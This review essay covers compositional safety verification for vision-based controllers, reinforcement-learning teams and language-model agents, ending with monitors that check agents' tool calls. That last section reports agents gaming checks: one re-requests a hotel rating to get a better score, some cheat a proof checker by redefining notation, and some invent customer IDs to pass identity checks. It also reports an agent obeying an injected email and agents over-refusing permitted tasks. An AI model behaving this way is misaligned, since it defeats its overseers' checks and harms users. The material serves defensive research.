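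The proof that this keeps the car safe relies on two main conditions. The true state must always be in the calculated set, and any action that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one. The second condition suits braking, since braking hard enough for a 20-metre gap is also enough for a 30-metre gap. It suits steering less well, because cars at the left and right edges of a lane are equally close to leaving it but need opposite corrections.

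Miao and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cruise-control system that also keeps the car in its lane. They combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. With perfect estimates, all 54 were safe. With estimates from two widely used networks, one for detecting vehicles and one for lane markings, only the nine clear-weather scenarios were safe. In the other 45, the car crashed or left its lane.

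The correction made 33 of those 45 scenarios safe. Because of the extra caution, the car took longer than it did with perfect estimates, but only by 2.8% on average. In the logs of the 12 remaining failures, Miao and colleagues found moments when the true state was outside the calculated set, so the theorem did not apply. They had learned the sets from about 5,000 samples, and on test data the sets contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

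Of the three controllers, one had nine of the 12 failures and another had none, although all three used the same networks and correction method. The effect of a missed state therefore seems to depend on the controller as well as on the vision.

### Proofs, tests and assumptions in one argument

Perception contracts use a proof for one condition and data for the other. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lets engineers choose the kind of evidence for each component's contract separately. The evidence can be a machine-checked proof, simulation tests or an assumption, such as a sensor manufacturer's specification.

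Each piece of evidence gives a lower bound p on the probability that a contract holds, with confidence c. When two contracts combine, the tool adds their possible failure rates and multiplies the confidences, which gives a bound of p₁ + p₂ − 1 with confidence c₁c₂. This requires the pieces of evidence to be independent.

Vin and colleagues' first example is an automatic emergency brake that takes the median of three distance estimates, from a radar, a laser and a camera with a neural network. They assume that the radar is accurate to within 0.1 metres if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and that the laser is equally accurate in clear weather. When two of the three estimates are that accurate, the median must be too, whatever the camera's network outputs. A proof of this covers 35% of the simulated conditions, so the tests only have to cover the other 65%.

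They also prove that the controller brakes fully when the estimated distance is too short, and assume that the brakes then work as specified with at least 99% probability. Eight hours of simulation gave a bound of 95.59% for the distance estimate. The bound for the whole system is therefore 95.59 + 99 − 100 = 94.59%, with 99.8% confidence. Testing the distance estimate in all conditions for the same time, without using the sensor specifications, gave a bound of 91.55% for the whole system.

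The published counts do not fully support this comparison. In the 65% of conditions without sensor guarantees, 197 of 3,643 valid tests failed, or 5.4%. If the distance estimate never failed in the other 35%, the failure rate across all conditions should be about 3.5%, and the simpler method would have given a bound of about 94.4%. But 220 of the 3,594 tests across all conditions failed, or 6.1%. Either the simulated sensors sometimes break the guarantees the proof assumes, or the two sets of tests differed in some other way. Most of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the assumption rather than from better use of testing time.

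The second example, a drone that flies along a wall in wind, does not have this problem. The combined argument gave a bound of 99.81%, compared with 99.61% for testing alone, both with 99.9% confidence. Neither set of tests found a failure, so the bounds depend only on how many situations each method covered. Testing alone covered 1,752, while the combined argument covered 3,718, of which 1,980 needed no simulation because the proof and the sensor specifications already applied.

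Vin and colleagues wrote the proofs for the brake by hand, which took considerable time. The AI coding agent Claude Code wrote the proofs for the drone in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the statements to be proved and the proof checker Lean verifies each proof, so there is no need to trust the AI. The result still depends on the simulator, and Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

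### An environment that somebody has to describe

These methods all produce a certificate whose guarantee about the controller and vehicle is stronger than its guarantee about the vision. The first holds for any network that meets the stated requirement, as long as the equations are right. The second holds only in the environment defined by the collected images, the specified weather or the sensor's rated conditions.

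*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divides the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. Assuming at least a 90% probability that an aircraft without a monitor starts centred and straight, the worst-case probability that it breaks its limits within 40 time steps was 3.0% in bright light and 55.1% in the dark. Pooling all the images gave 30.7%, which greatly overstates the risk in bright light and understates it in the dark.

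Watson and colleagues also derive a bound for light that changes unpredictably. Suppose an aircraft has at most probability ε of failing in any 20-step period, bright or dark, and if it doesn't fail, it ends the period in a state where the same bound applies. Then the probability that it fails within k periods, in any order, is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. They prove that this holds for TaxiNet with ε = 0.306, which gives a bound of 52% after two periods. Nobody has to predict the order of the lighting conditions, but an expert still has to list the conditions and supply images of each. A snow-covered taxiway, for example, would need separate images and a separate calculation.

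*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check whether an old certificate still applies in a new environment. The model gives a range for the probability of each possible estimate, and a model checker calculates the worst failure rate within those ranges. The method then uses data from the new environment to calculate how likely the true probabilities there are to fall within the ranges. The certificate becomes a nested statement, for example that there is a 95% chance that the model fits this airport and that, if it does, at least 99% of journeys are safe. The probability that the model fits can fall as conditions change, but only after somebody collects data in the new conditions.

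## Teams of reinforcement-learning agents: when each relies on the others

The taxiing aircraft had only one learned component, but teams of robots or cars can consist entirely of agents trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. The safe actions for one agent then often depend on what the others do, so each agent's guarantee may rely on the others'. In that case the basic assume-guarantee rule no longer applies, because it needs one component that keeps its guarantee in any surroundings.

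### Circular reasoning

Suppose component A outputs x and component B outputs y. A guarantees that x is at most 1 if y is at most 1, and B guarantees that y is at most 1 if x is at most 1. These guarantees do not ensure that both outputs stay at or below 1. If A copies y and B copies x, with no delay, then x = y = 5 is possible. Neither component has broken its guarantee, because neither assumption holds.

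The argument works if the components respond with a delay and start in a safe state. Suppose each component copies the other's previous output, and both outputs start at or below 1. If both are at most 1 at one step, they are at most 1 at the next, so by induction they never exceed 1. The same reasoning applies to any two components that start safely, provided each one's guarantee holds for one step longer than its assumption does. If a violation ever occurred, there would be a first one, and the component responsible would have broken its guarantee while its assumption still held. The safe start is necessary because if both outputs in the example started at 5, they would stay at 5.

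This argument fails for liveness properties, which have no first moment of violation. Suppose two robots wait at a narrow doorway, and each guarantees that it will eventually go through if the other eventually does. If both wait forever, both guarantees hold because neither assumption is true, with or without a delay.

### The limits of circular rules

A circular rule therefore needs a side condition, such as a delay and a safe start, that excludes cases like x = y = 5. Maier (2003), in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete*, considers three things one might want from such a rule:

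- **Soundness:** the rule never leads to a false conclusion.
- **Completeness:** the side condition holds whenever the rule's premises and its conclusion are all true, so the rule never rejects a case unnecessarily.
- **Compositionality:** nobody has to examine two components together to check the premises or the side condition.

Maier proves that no circular rule can be sound, complete and easy to check, even for ordinary safety properties. In one of his examples, the side condition is that neither of the two properties implies the other. In a toy setting with only four possible properties, this makes the rule sound and easy to check, but it excludes the trivial case where both properties are always true. In another example, the side condition is that the whole system has both properties. That rule is sound and complete, but checking it requires the analysis the rule was meant to avoid.

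Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) nevertheless derive a circular rule and prove it sound and complete. They define completeness differently, requiring that every true property have some proof that uses the rule. The proof may include auxiliary assertions about the interface, but whoever writes it has to find suitable ones.

### Continuous time

In continuous time there is no next step for a guarantee to reach. Suppose A and B follow the equations

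dx/dt = √y and dy/dt = √x,

and both outputs start at 0. A keeps x at 0 for as long as y is 0, and B does the reverse. Yet x = y = t²/4 also satisfies both equations. Both outputs leave 0 together, and there is no first moment of violation, because at any time after the start the violation has already happened.

*Assume-guarantee contracts for continuous-time systems* (Saoud, Girard and Fribourg, 2021) therefore distinguishes two ways to satisfy a contract. A component satisfies it weakly if the guarantee holds up to time t whenever the assumption does. The component satisfies it strongly if the guarantee on its output also holds for a short time afterwards, until t + δ, where δ must be positive but can vary during a run. This margin is the continuous version of the extra step that Abadi and Lamport required. In the example, A satisfies its contract only weakly, because x leaves 0 at the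 same moment as y.

Saoud and colleagues prove that weak satisfaction is enough if the connections between components contain no cycles, but that cycles generally require strong satisfaction. *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (2024) reaches the same conclusion for systems that combine continuous motion with sudden jumps.

Contracts that only require signals to stay within fixed sets are an exception. For these, weak satisfaction is enough even with cycles, provided the equations are well-behaved, which usually means that a small change in a signal causes only a proportionately small change in the rates. The square root fails this condition because its slope at 0 is infinite. *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (2023) also points to a counterexample with equations that fail it.

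### A small-gain theorem for contracts

A fixed contract guarantees nothing if its assumption fails even slightly. A parametric contract instead gives a guarantee for each level of the assumption. *Compositional Set Invariance in Network Systems with Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2018) defines it with a function that turns the assumption's parameter into the guarantee's parameter. For example:

- A guarantees |x| ≤ 0.5b + 1 if |y| ≤ b.
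- B guarantees |y| ≤ 0.8a + 1 if |x| ≤ a.

Suppose B's output y can never exceed 100 in size, whatever A does. Then |x| is at most 51, so |y| is at most 41.8, so |x| is at most 21.9. Repeating these steps brings the bounds toward 2.5 for |x| and 3 for |y|, with each round multiplying the remaining distance to these values by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the product were above 1, further rounds would not improve on the original bound of 100.

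This is the gain test from the amplifier loop, expressed in terms of contracts. *A Small Gain Theorem for Parametric Assume-Guarantee Contracts* established the connection between the two, and Al Khatib and Zamani use a similar condition to design controllers one component at a time.

The argument still needs an initial bound, because these contracts guarantee nothing about unbounded signals. Saoud and colleagues point out that earlier work on discrete-time systems requires at least one component to satisfy its contract for some parameter value, regardless of the others. In their view, this avoids the main difficulty of circular reasoning. Their framework recovers versions of the small-gain theorem in continuous time.

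Circular rules for components that behave randomly can also start from a property that one component satisfies by itself. *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (2025) and *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026) extend a circular rule to components whose exact probabilities are unknown. In the 2026 version, the proof uses the first component's property to show that the other component satisfies a second property, then uses that second property and the first component's behavior to establish the final guarantee.

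### One shield for each agent

A shield is a runtime monitor that engineers compute in advance from a model of the system and a safety property. They start with all the safe states and repeatedly delete any state from which no action is certain to lead to a remaining state, until there are none left to delete. In each remaining state, the shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to a remaining state. The safety guarantee holds during and after training, whatever the agent's weights or learning rule.

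A single shield for a whole team requires the agents to share information constantly, and the time to compute it grows exponentially with the number of variables. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling instead compute a separate shield for each agent, using only what that agent can observe.

The main example is a line of cars, numbered from back to front. Once a second, each car except the front one chooses whether to brake, accelerate or keep its speed. It sees its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between them, which must stay between 0 and 200 metres. A car in the middle cannot guarantee this by itself. If the car behind hits it, both come to a standstill, and the middle car can no longer avoid a collision with the car in front. It therefore has to rely on the shield of the car behind.

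The proof rule has three steps:

1. Choose a safety property for each agent, so that together these properties imply the one wanted for the whole system.
2. Put the agents in order. For each agent, remove from the model any behaviour that breaks the properties of earlier agents, and calculate a shield that enforces the agent's own property in what remains.
3. Check that the shields always leave the team at least one permitted joint action.

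The shields then guarantee the system property without any communication between agents. The rear car has no car behind it, so it comes first in the reasoning and relies on no other car. The second car relies on the first, and the third on the first two, so the reasoning is never circular.

Brorholt and colleagues tried to calculate a central shield for three cars, two of them controlled, but stopped after 12 hours with less than 3% of the work done. When they cut the maximum distance to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For the full 200 metres, one car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and they could reuse it for all nine controlled cars in a line of ten. Their second example was a chemical plant with ten connected storage tanks, and calculating all the shields took less than a second.

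The order also helps with learning, because the shields prevent collisions from behind and a car's experience therefore depends only on the traffic ahead. This lets Brorholt and colleagues train the cars one at a time from front to back, the reverse of the order used for the safety proof. They scored each team by the sum of the distances between cars over 100 seconds, where lower is better. Their method scored 26,435, or about 29 metres per gap, compared with 71,871 for cars that chose randomly among permitted actions. The best unshielded team scored 16,854, but its cars drove so close together that they risked crashing. Unshielded teams still had many unsafe runs after training, while the shielded teams had none in the tests.

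These guarantees depend on the model that produced the shields. Brorholt and colleagues also chose the agents' safety properties by hand, and call finding suitable ones "an art". In the chemical plant, only the last two tanks originally had to avoid running empty. The researchers could produce the shields only after extending this requirement to all ten tanks, so that each could rely on the tanks that supplied it.

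### Certifying mutual reliance

Some teams have no suitable order, and treating every teammate as unpredictable can rule out the best behaviour. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example with two agents that each choose 0 or 1. Only the joint choice (1, 1) is unsafe, and (1, 0) earns the most reward. If each shield must ensure safety whatever the other agent chooses, both shields permit only 0, which rules out (1, 0). If the second agent is obliged always to choose 0, the first can safely choose 1.

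Adalat and colleagues therefore give every agent an obligation and certify all the obligations together. They combine a model of the environment with a small monitor for each obligation, then delete states much as an ordinary shield calculation does. A state remains only if no obligation has failed and each agent can be given its own list of permitted actions so that, whichever actions the agents choose from their lists, the next state also remains. If the initial state remains, the lists become the agents' shields.

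The proof uses the same induction as the delayed example. The team starts in a surviving state, and every permitted joint action leads to another surviving state. Each agent can rely on the others because the calculation has checked all their permitted actions together. The method allows only safety properties as obligations, so it excludes mutual promises to act eventually.

The certification is not compositional by Maier's definition, because it examines the environment and all the obligations together. Only the finished shields operate separately. The method therefore loses some of the computational advantage of Brorholt and colleagues' approach, but it allows circular reliance. Each agent must also be able to work out its own list from what it observes.

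One of the six test environments has two doors, each of which stays open only while an agent stands on its pressure plate. A third agent, the runner, has to pass through both and must always have a way back until the team reaches the goal. Ordinary separate shields must assume that the other agents could step off at any time, so they never let the runner enter a doorway. Contracts require the other two agents to stay on their plates, so the runner can cross.

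Ordinary separate shields could not enforce the chosen safety property in three of the six environments. In the other three, teams with contract shields earned more reward than teams with ordinary shields and approached the performance of a centrally controlled team.

The search for obligations is partly automatic. In the largest cases, the program considered up to 12,001 sets of obligations and certified up to 390. A separate algorithm then tries the certified sets during training and favours those that bring the team more reward. It changes sets only between episodes, so safety does not depend on which certified set it picks. However, it is not guaranteed to find the best set, and the best safe behaviour may not fit any of the certified sets.

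### Contracts for finishing a task

Shields do not make a team finish its task. In *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, Klukas and Neary (2026) write task-completion contracts for agents with different abilities. In their running example, a king, a knight and a rook move around a maze much as they would on a chessboard. They open gates by standing on coloured plates so that the king can reach a throne.

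An automaton, a diagram of states and the events that connect them, describes the team's task. Each contract covers part of it and contains five things:

- **Subtask:** the events that the contract covers, such as pressing the yellow plate.
- **Automaton:** a record of how far the subtask has progressed in relation to the rest of the task.
- **Timeout:** how long the agent has to bring about each event.
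- **Success probability:** the minimum probability of doing so in time, from every state in which the agent might have to start.
- **Dispatch behaviour:** the rule for choosing which event the team attempts next.

The timeout and the dispatch rule avoid the problem of the two robots at the doorway. With the timeout, a missed deadline is a failure at a definite moment, and the dispatch rule determines which agent must act first.

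Klukas and Neary also prove that any suitable team automaton can be divided into small automata, one for each event. They count each occurrence of a repeated event as a separate event. In the maze, the knight, which can jump over walls, must press the yellow plate first, and the rook must press it again later while the knight stands on the blue plate. Each small automaton has three states: "armed" if the team may need the event later, "active" if the event is possible now, and "resolved" if the team can no longer need it.

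Suppose the task is to press yellow, then press red, then reach the throne. The automaton for red starts in the state "armed", moves to "active" after yellow is pressed, and moves to "resolved" after red is pressed. It doesn't need to track the throne. Together, the small automata reproduce the original exactly if each event leads to a definite next state and every state is reachable and can lead to a single final state. Earlier methods had to search through possible ways to divide the task and check whether each one preserved it.

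If each of the three events succeeds with probability at least 0.98, the team succeeds with probability at least 0.98³, or about 0.94. Multiplying is valid because each contract covers the worst possible starting state, so it holds however the previous agent left the maze.

The training algorithm assigns agents to events and calculates the success probability required for each event. It trains the agents that fall short, estimates their success rates again and repeats the calculation. In the maze, after about 940,000 training steps, the king succeeded in 1% of attempts at one plate and 55% of attempts at the throne. The algorithm switched to another route and reassigned some of the plates. After 2.75 million steps, all six estimated success rates on the new route were at least 98%.

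As with other contracts, any agent that satisfies the contract can replace another, as long as the assignment is physically possible. The knight, for example, cannot hold two plates at once. The agents can also be quite different internally. In a cooking benchmark, one "component" is the time the soup takes to cook, and its success probability comes from a calculation instead of training.

### What the success rates establish

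Klukas and Neary tested the method on three simulated tasks, two with buttons and one with cooks. For each task, they trained five teams with different random seeds and gave each team 50 final tests, for a total of 250. All the final tests they report were successful. If all 250 tests on a task succeeded, the five teams' average success rate on that task is at least 98.8%, with 95% confidence.

The three baseline methods were less consistent, but the comparison has limits. Klukas and Neary evaluated their own agents using the action each one rated best, while the baseline agents chose actions at random according to their learned probabilities. Training the baselines also took about 7 to 11 times as long in short timing tests:

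| Task | Contract method | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Buttons | 1.1 seconds | 10.2–10.8 seconds |
| Four Buttons | 1.9 seconds | 14.1–15.7 seconds |
| Asymmetric Advantages (cooking) | 132 seconds | 1,369–1,447 seconds |

These figures are medians over three seeds, with training cut short. They measure the time to process a set amount of training, not the time to reach a given success rate. The contract method stores its policies in tables, while the baselines train neural networks, which alone could explain much of the difference. Klukas and Neary say that the tests do not establish a speedup for full training.

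The success estimates used during training are weaker than the contracts require. Each estimate comes from 128 trial runs with sampled starting states, whereas the contract covers the worst starting state. Suppose an agent always fails from one state that accounts for 1% of the samples. There is a 28% chance that none of the 128 runs starts there, so the agent could appear perfect even though its worst-case success probability is 0. If the previous agent usually finishes in that state, the team will usually fail. Multiplying average success rates would miss this dependence between failures. Klukas and Neary acknowledge that their estimates are not certified lower bounds, and that certification would need bounds covering every starting state.

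The proof also assumes that idle agents do not interfere with the agent that is acting. This holds in the maze because several pieces can occupy the same square. If they couldn't, an idle rook could block a corridor, and the knight's contract would no longer describe what the knight can do in the team. Only one event can be in progress at a time, so some tasks take longer than they would if agents worked in parallel.

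Finally, someone has to supply the team automaton and a reliable way to recognize each event. In a simulation, the program registers when an agent presses a plate. Physical robots would need sensors, and if one robot missed an event that the others detected, its automaton would fall out of sync with theirs.

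## A language-model agent: contracts enforced at its tool calls

The robots in Klukas and Neary's maze must bring about a fixed list of events, so their trainers can estimate how reliably each one succeeds. A language-model agent has no such list. It handles requests in ordinary language by making tool calls, which are structured commands to other software, such as "refund $30 to this customer". Its input can be any text, including an attacker's, and nobody can prove in advance how the model will respond to all of it. Monitoring the text the model writes isn't enough either. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (2026) cites experiments by Cartagena and Teixeira in which safety training that worked on a model's text did not carry over to its tool calls.

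Nobody can establish that a language model alone satisfies an assume-guarantee contract, but engineers can instead require every tool call to pass a monitor that blocks any step that would break the guarantee. The agent and the monitor together then satisfy the contract, whatever the agent would have done by itself. Monitoring is also easier here than on the taxiing aircraft, because the monitor can observe the tool calls directly, while the aircraft's monitor had to infer its true position.

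### A refund policy as an automaton

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes such a monitor, ContrAgent. It is built from predicates, which are yes-or-no tests that a program can evaluate on each call without using a model. Some check a discrete fact, such as whether the agent is calling the refund tool or whether an argument matches a pattern. Others compare a number, such as a refund amount or the number of calls so far, with a limit.

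Temporal logic combines these tests into requirements on a whole session. In the paper's example, a refund needs prior approval and may not exceed $42:

(¬refund U approval) ∧ G(refund → amount ≤ 42).

U means "until" and G means "always". ContrAgent translates such a formula into a finite automaton, which for this policy needs only three states:

| Current state | Approval | Refund up to $42 | Refund over $42 | Any other call |
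|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Approved | Failed | Failed | Waiting |
| Approved | Approved | Approved | Failed | Approved |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

Suppose approval has arrived and the agent proposes a refund of $50. The call would move the automaton to "failed", so the monitor rejects the call before any money moves and removes it from the record. The automaton stays in "approved", and the agent receives a message explaining the rejection and can try again. Separate counters hold the amounts and totals, which keeps the automaton finite, and the time per check does not grow with the length of the session.

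The monitor enforces the formula literally. The limit applies to each call, so two refunds of $42 would both pass unless the formula also limits the number of refunds or their total. The "until" also requires an approval to occur at some point, so a session in which nobody wants a refund ends in a violation. Adding "or no refund ever happens" to the formula prevents this.

### Whose fault it was

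A contract also has an assumption, for example that the company's policy service supplies valid authorizations. ContrAgent runs a second automaton for the assumption and combines the two into one of three verdicts:

- **IDLE:** the assumption has failed for good, so the contract no longer binds the agent.
- **FAIL:** the guarantee has failed for good, and the assumption has not.
- **ACTIVE:** neither has happened yet, although the agent may still owe an action.

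If the policy service returns an invalid authorization, the verdict is IDLE and the operator should check the service. If the agent proposes a $50 refund with a valid authorization, the verdict is FAIL and the operator should check the agent. During operation, the monitor can intervene in both cases. It can keep a tool result that breaks an assumption from reaching the agent, but it cannot undo what the tool has already done.

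### Results on four benchmarks

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent once on live agents and three times on recorded sessions. All the agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier.

| Benchmark | What the monitor had to do | Main result | Median checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOPBench | Enforce operating procedures in seven customer-service domains, live | Correct blocking of forbidden tasks rose from 32% to 98% | 0.10 ms per call |
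| AgentDojo | Block calls caused by instructions hidden in emails and web pages | Successful attacks fell from 18.0% to 5.3% | 0.16 ms per call |
| R-Judge | Find the unsafe sessions among 571 records | 97% precision, 87% recall | 0.04 ms per record |
| τ²-bench | Find breaches of written policy in 4,464 sessions | Claude 3.7 completed no task four times out of four without a breach | 0.59 ms per call |

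With ContrAgent, the agents completed 90% of the permitted tasks on SOPBench, compared with 91% without a monitor. Putting the procedure in the agent's instructions gave 94% correct blocking but cut success on permitted tasks to 64%, because the agent refused too often. Having a second language model judge every call blocked as well as ContrAgent did, but only 24% of permitted tasks succeeded. With a weaker agent, the written instructions blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. The weaker agent's success rate with ContrAgent fell to 68%, since the monitor cannot make an agent more capable.

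In a replay of older SOPBench sessions, the same contracts did less well, catching 75% of 5,435 recorded violations by 23 models and only 55% of those by the model used in the live test. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to rules that the contracts do not cover, but do not explain why the gap is so much smaller in the live test. The recorded sessions may contain harder cases than the 280 live tasks, but the 98% is probably optimistic for procedures in general.

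In the AgentDojo test, the monitor treats any address or account that first appears in a tool's output as untrusted, and blocks calls that send something there unless the target is legitimate for the task. This result has a different weakness, because the list of legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's own reference solutions, which a company deploying the monitor would not have. Still, the monitor compares well with a classifier that detects injected text. With GPT-4o, the classifier reduced successful attacks from 47.7% to about 8%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 72.6% to 41.9%. With ContrAgent, 11.1% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 71.8% of ordinary tasks.

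Almost all of Claude 3.7's breaches on τ²-bench were of one rule, which forbids writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks it completed cleanly all four times rises from zero to between 19% and 59%, depending on the domain.

### A proof with every call

ContrAgent's rules describe which calls the agent may make. Whoever writes them has to work out in advance which calls could lead to a bad outcome, and a simple rule will often forbid harmless calls too. For example, if the budget for three hotel nights is 2,000 euros, a limit of 600 euros a night keeps the total within budget, but it also forbids one night at 900 euros and two at 500, which would total only 1,900.

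Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, avoid this by having the parties write down only the conditions that must remain true. With each tool call, the agent has to send a mathematical proof that the call preserves those conditions. A program called the Airlock runs the call only after checking that the proof is correct. The idea comes from proof-carrying code, a 1990s method in which a program arrives with a proof of its own safety. The untrusted agent has to find the proof, which can be very hard, but checking it can still be easy.

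The Airlock itself writes the statement that the agent must prove. Let C be the contract's clauses, v what the agent can see, and D(i, s, s′) a model of the tool, which is true if a call with input i that starts in state s could pass through state s′. The agent must prove that, for every state s that satisfies C and looks like v:

1. D(i, s, s′) is true for at least one s′, and
2. C(s′) is true for every s′ with D(i, s, s′).

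The second condition covers every answer the outside world might give, every fact hidden from the agent and every intermediate moment of the call. The first condition excludes calls that the model does not describe. The model lists no outcomes for such a call, so the second condition would hold simply because there was nothing to check.

If the agent has committed 900 euros and wants to book a room for up to 500, the budget part of the proof is the calculation 900 + 500 ≤ 2,000. For a room at 1,200 euros, the statement is false, so no proof exists.

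It matters that the Airlock writes the statement, because an agent that could change it to "true" would have a valid proof that established nothing about the call. Ciliberto and colleagues note that agents have already cheated a proof-submission system by redefining its notation.

### The travel contract

In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The family cannot inspect the agent. The contract has three clauses:

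- Total commitments, including fees, stay within 2,000 euros.
- The passport goes only to the designated consulate.
- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The ratings come from a language model with a fixed prompt, which both parties choose when they sign. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's fee of 300 euros.

The agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no recorded rating, so the booking would break the third clause and the Airlock blocks the call. The agent then requests a rating and gets a 5. It requests another to try to get a higher score, but under the contract the first rating is final. It books the Hotel Aurora instead, which scores 8, for 900 euros.

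Later the agent downloads its email and finds a message, supposedly from the visa office, asking for the passport to be sent to an unfamiliar address. The agent tries to comply, and the Airlock refuses again. The Airlock refused both calls because they came without valid proofs, not because it detected the commission or the fraud. The agent's first request for the fee also fails, because the visa is still pending. Once the consulate grants the visa and all three nights are booked, the agent can prove that it has reached the goal, and the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family.

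Prices can change while the agent looks for a proof, so each proof has to remain valid for a stated number of the Airlock's control steps. During these steps, the Airlock checks the state and can end the contract if waiting becomes unsafe. If the proof arrives too late, the agent has to start again from a newer view.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, for every agent and every sequence of requests and proofs, all the clauses hold at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes. The proof is by induction over accepted calls and control steps, like the one for shields. It does not depend on how the agent chooses its calls, so it covers malicious agents as well as careless ones, and the agency can replace its model without redoing the proof.

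Some of the assumptions are about the machinery. The proof checker must be sound, the Airlock must run as designed, and its own control steps must satisfy the clauses. Three other assumptions are harder to meet in practice.

**Isolation.** The agent must have no way to act except through the Airlock. If it also has the family's card number and spends 1,500 euros directly, the Airlock's record still shows 900 euros, which satisfies the clause, but the family has spent 2,400. Allowing for such spending in the tool models would not help, because any call could then coincide with an overspend and the agent could never prove that a call was safe. The usual solution is to run the agent in a sandbox without network access. If the model runs on another company's servers, that company still sees everything the agent sees, so the contract has to allow for this.

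**Faithful tool models.** The models must include everything that a tool can do, and the Airlock's records must match the world. For payments, the Airlock reserves the full amount in its ledger before it sends the instruction, so that the agent can't commit the same money again before a receipt arrives. The reservation is sufficient only if the payment provider never charges more than the limit, which neither the family nor the agency can prove. An authentic booking confirmation shows that the hotel sent it, but the hotel can still cancel. The parties can only decide who is responsible for such conditions and what evidence they will accept.

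*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026), which describes a similar monitor, points out that enforcement does not repair mistakes in the contract. If a contract requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, every call can pass and the trip can still be useless. In the travel contract, the formal goal requires only some booked hotel on each night and a granted visa, so the agency could book three hotels in three different cities and still earn its fee.

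Such mistakes are likely if language models write the contracts. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and called specification the bottleneck of the field. On one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. The reviewers rate the certainty of most of the field's main findings as very low, since each rests on one or two studies. ContrAgent's developers use a language model to draft contracts, but they translate each formula back into ordinary language for a person to review. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that a model could search for absurd outcomes that satisfy a draft contract, such as the mismatched trip, and show them to the parties before they sign.

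They have checked their theorems with the proof assistant Lean. An agent that finds none of the required proofs does no harm but also gets no work done, and they have not yet measured how often agents find the proofs in time or what resources this takes.

### Blocking an action and making one happen

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) characterizes exactly which policies a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a running system. A mechanism that can only halt the system can enforce only safety properties, because there is no definite moment to halt it when a required action has not happened.

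Suppose a contract requires the agent to send a confirmation after every refund. Until the session ends, ContrAgent can only record that the confirmation is outstanding. At the end it reminds the agent, and if the agent does nothing, the verdict becomes FAIL. A stricter contract can require the confirmation to be the next action. The monitor then rejects any other action, but the agent can still stop acting.

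A monitor that can act for itself has more options, such as sending the confirmation, but it could not make a hotel accept a booking. The ability to act also makes deadlines enforceable. "The contract closes within 30 days" is a safety property, and the Airlock can satisfy it without the agent's help by starting a refund in time. It cannot guarantee that the agent arranges the trip, or even that the bank completes the refund.

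Blocking non-compliant actions can leave an agent completing very few tasks. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) added a verifier to airline and retail agents built on two small open models. The verifier intervened against non-compliant actions in up to 94% of sessions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and without a violation. After a blocked action, they succeeded at most 21% of the time. The checking also doubled or nearly tripled the amount of text the models processed.

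This verifier was much weaker than ContrAgent or the Airlock. It was the same language model as the agent, and after three rejected attempts it let the last one through. Many of the violations were invented customer identifiers that got the agent past the identity check. So the 5% partly reflects violations the verifier let through, as well as the agents' difficulty in recovering. ContrAgent's 90% success on permitted tasks shows that the loss in task success can be small when the checks are exact and the agent is capable enough to find a permitted route. Even with ContrAgent, some healthcare tasks failed because the agent didn't try again after being told why its call had been blocked.

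### What each system proves about composition

ContrAgent checks each contract separately. Before deployment, it also tests whether all the contracts in a library can hold at the same time, and if they cannot, it lists the smallest sets that conflict. Xiao and colleagues call their formulation "a first step" toward composing the contracts of several agents and prove no theorem about it.

Proof-Carrying Contracts come with a composition theorem, but it covers only the composition of tools. A capability module packages the tools for one service, such as payments or bookings, with models of what those tools do and a proof that the module's records stay true. It also describes what may change while none of its tools is running, such as when a merchant charges a card for an earlier purchase.

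When a contract uses both modules, a payment call counts as "pay, while bookings are idle". The composition condition is that running a tool from one module changes the other module only in ways that the other's idle description allows. If this holds for every tool, then by the theorem the combined models and records are also faithful, so nobody has to verify each pair of tools again. The parties still need new arguments about the control step and about whether the clauses protect what the parties care about.

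New records that link the modules also need checking. Suppose the contract adds a register of completed purchases, each with its payment and its booking. If an entry means "the hotel is holding this room", a cancellation can make it false even though no one has changed the register. An entry that means "the hotel confirmed this room" stays true after a cancellation.

All of this concerns one agent under one contract. Ciliberto and colleagues leave resource sharing and subcontracting between agents to a second paper. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* has a machine-checked composition result, but only in one direction and under a compatibility condition.

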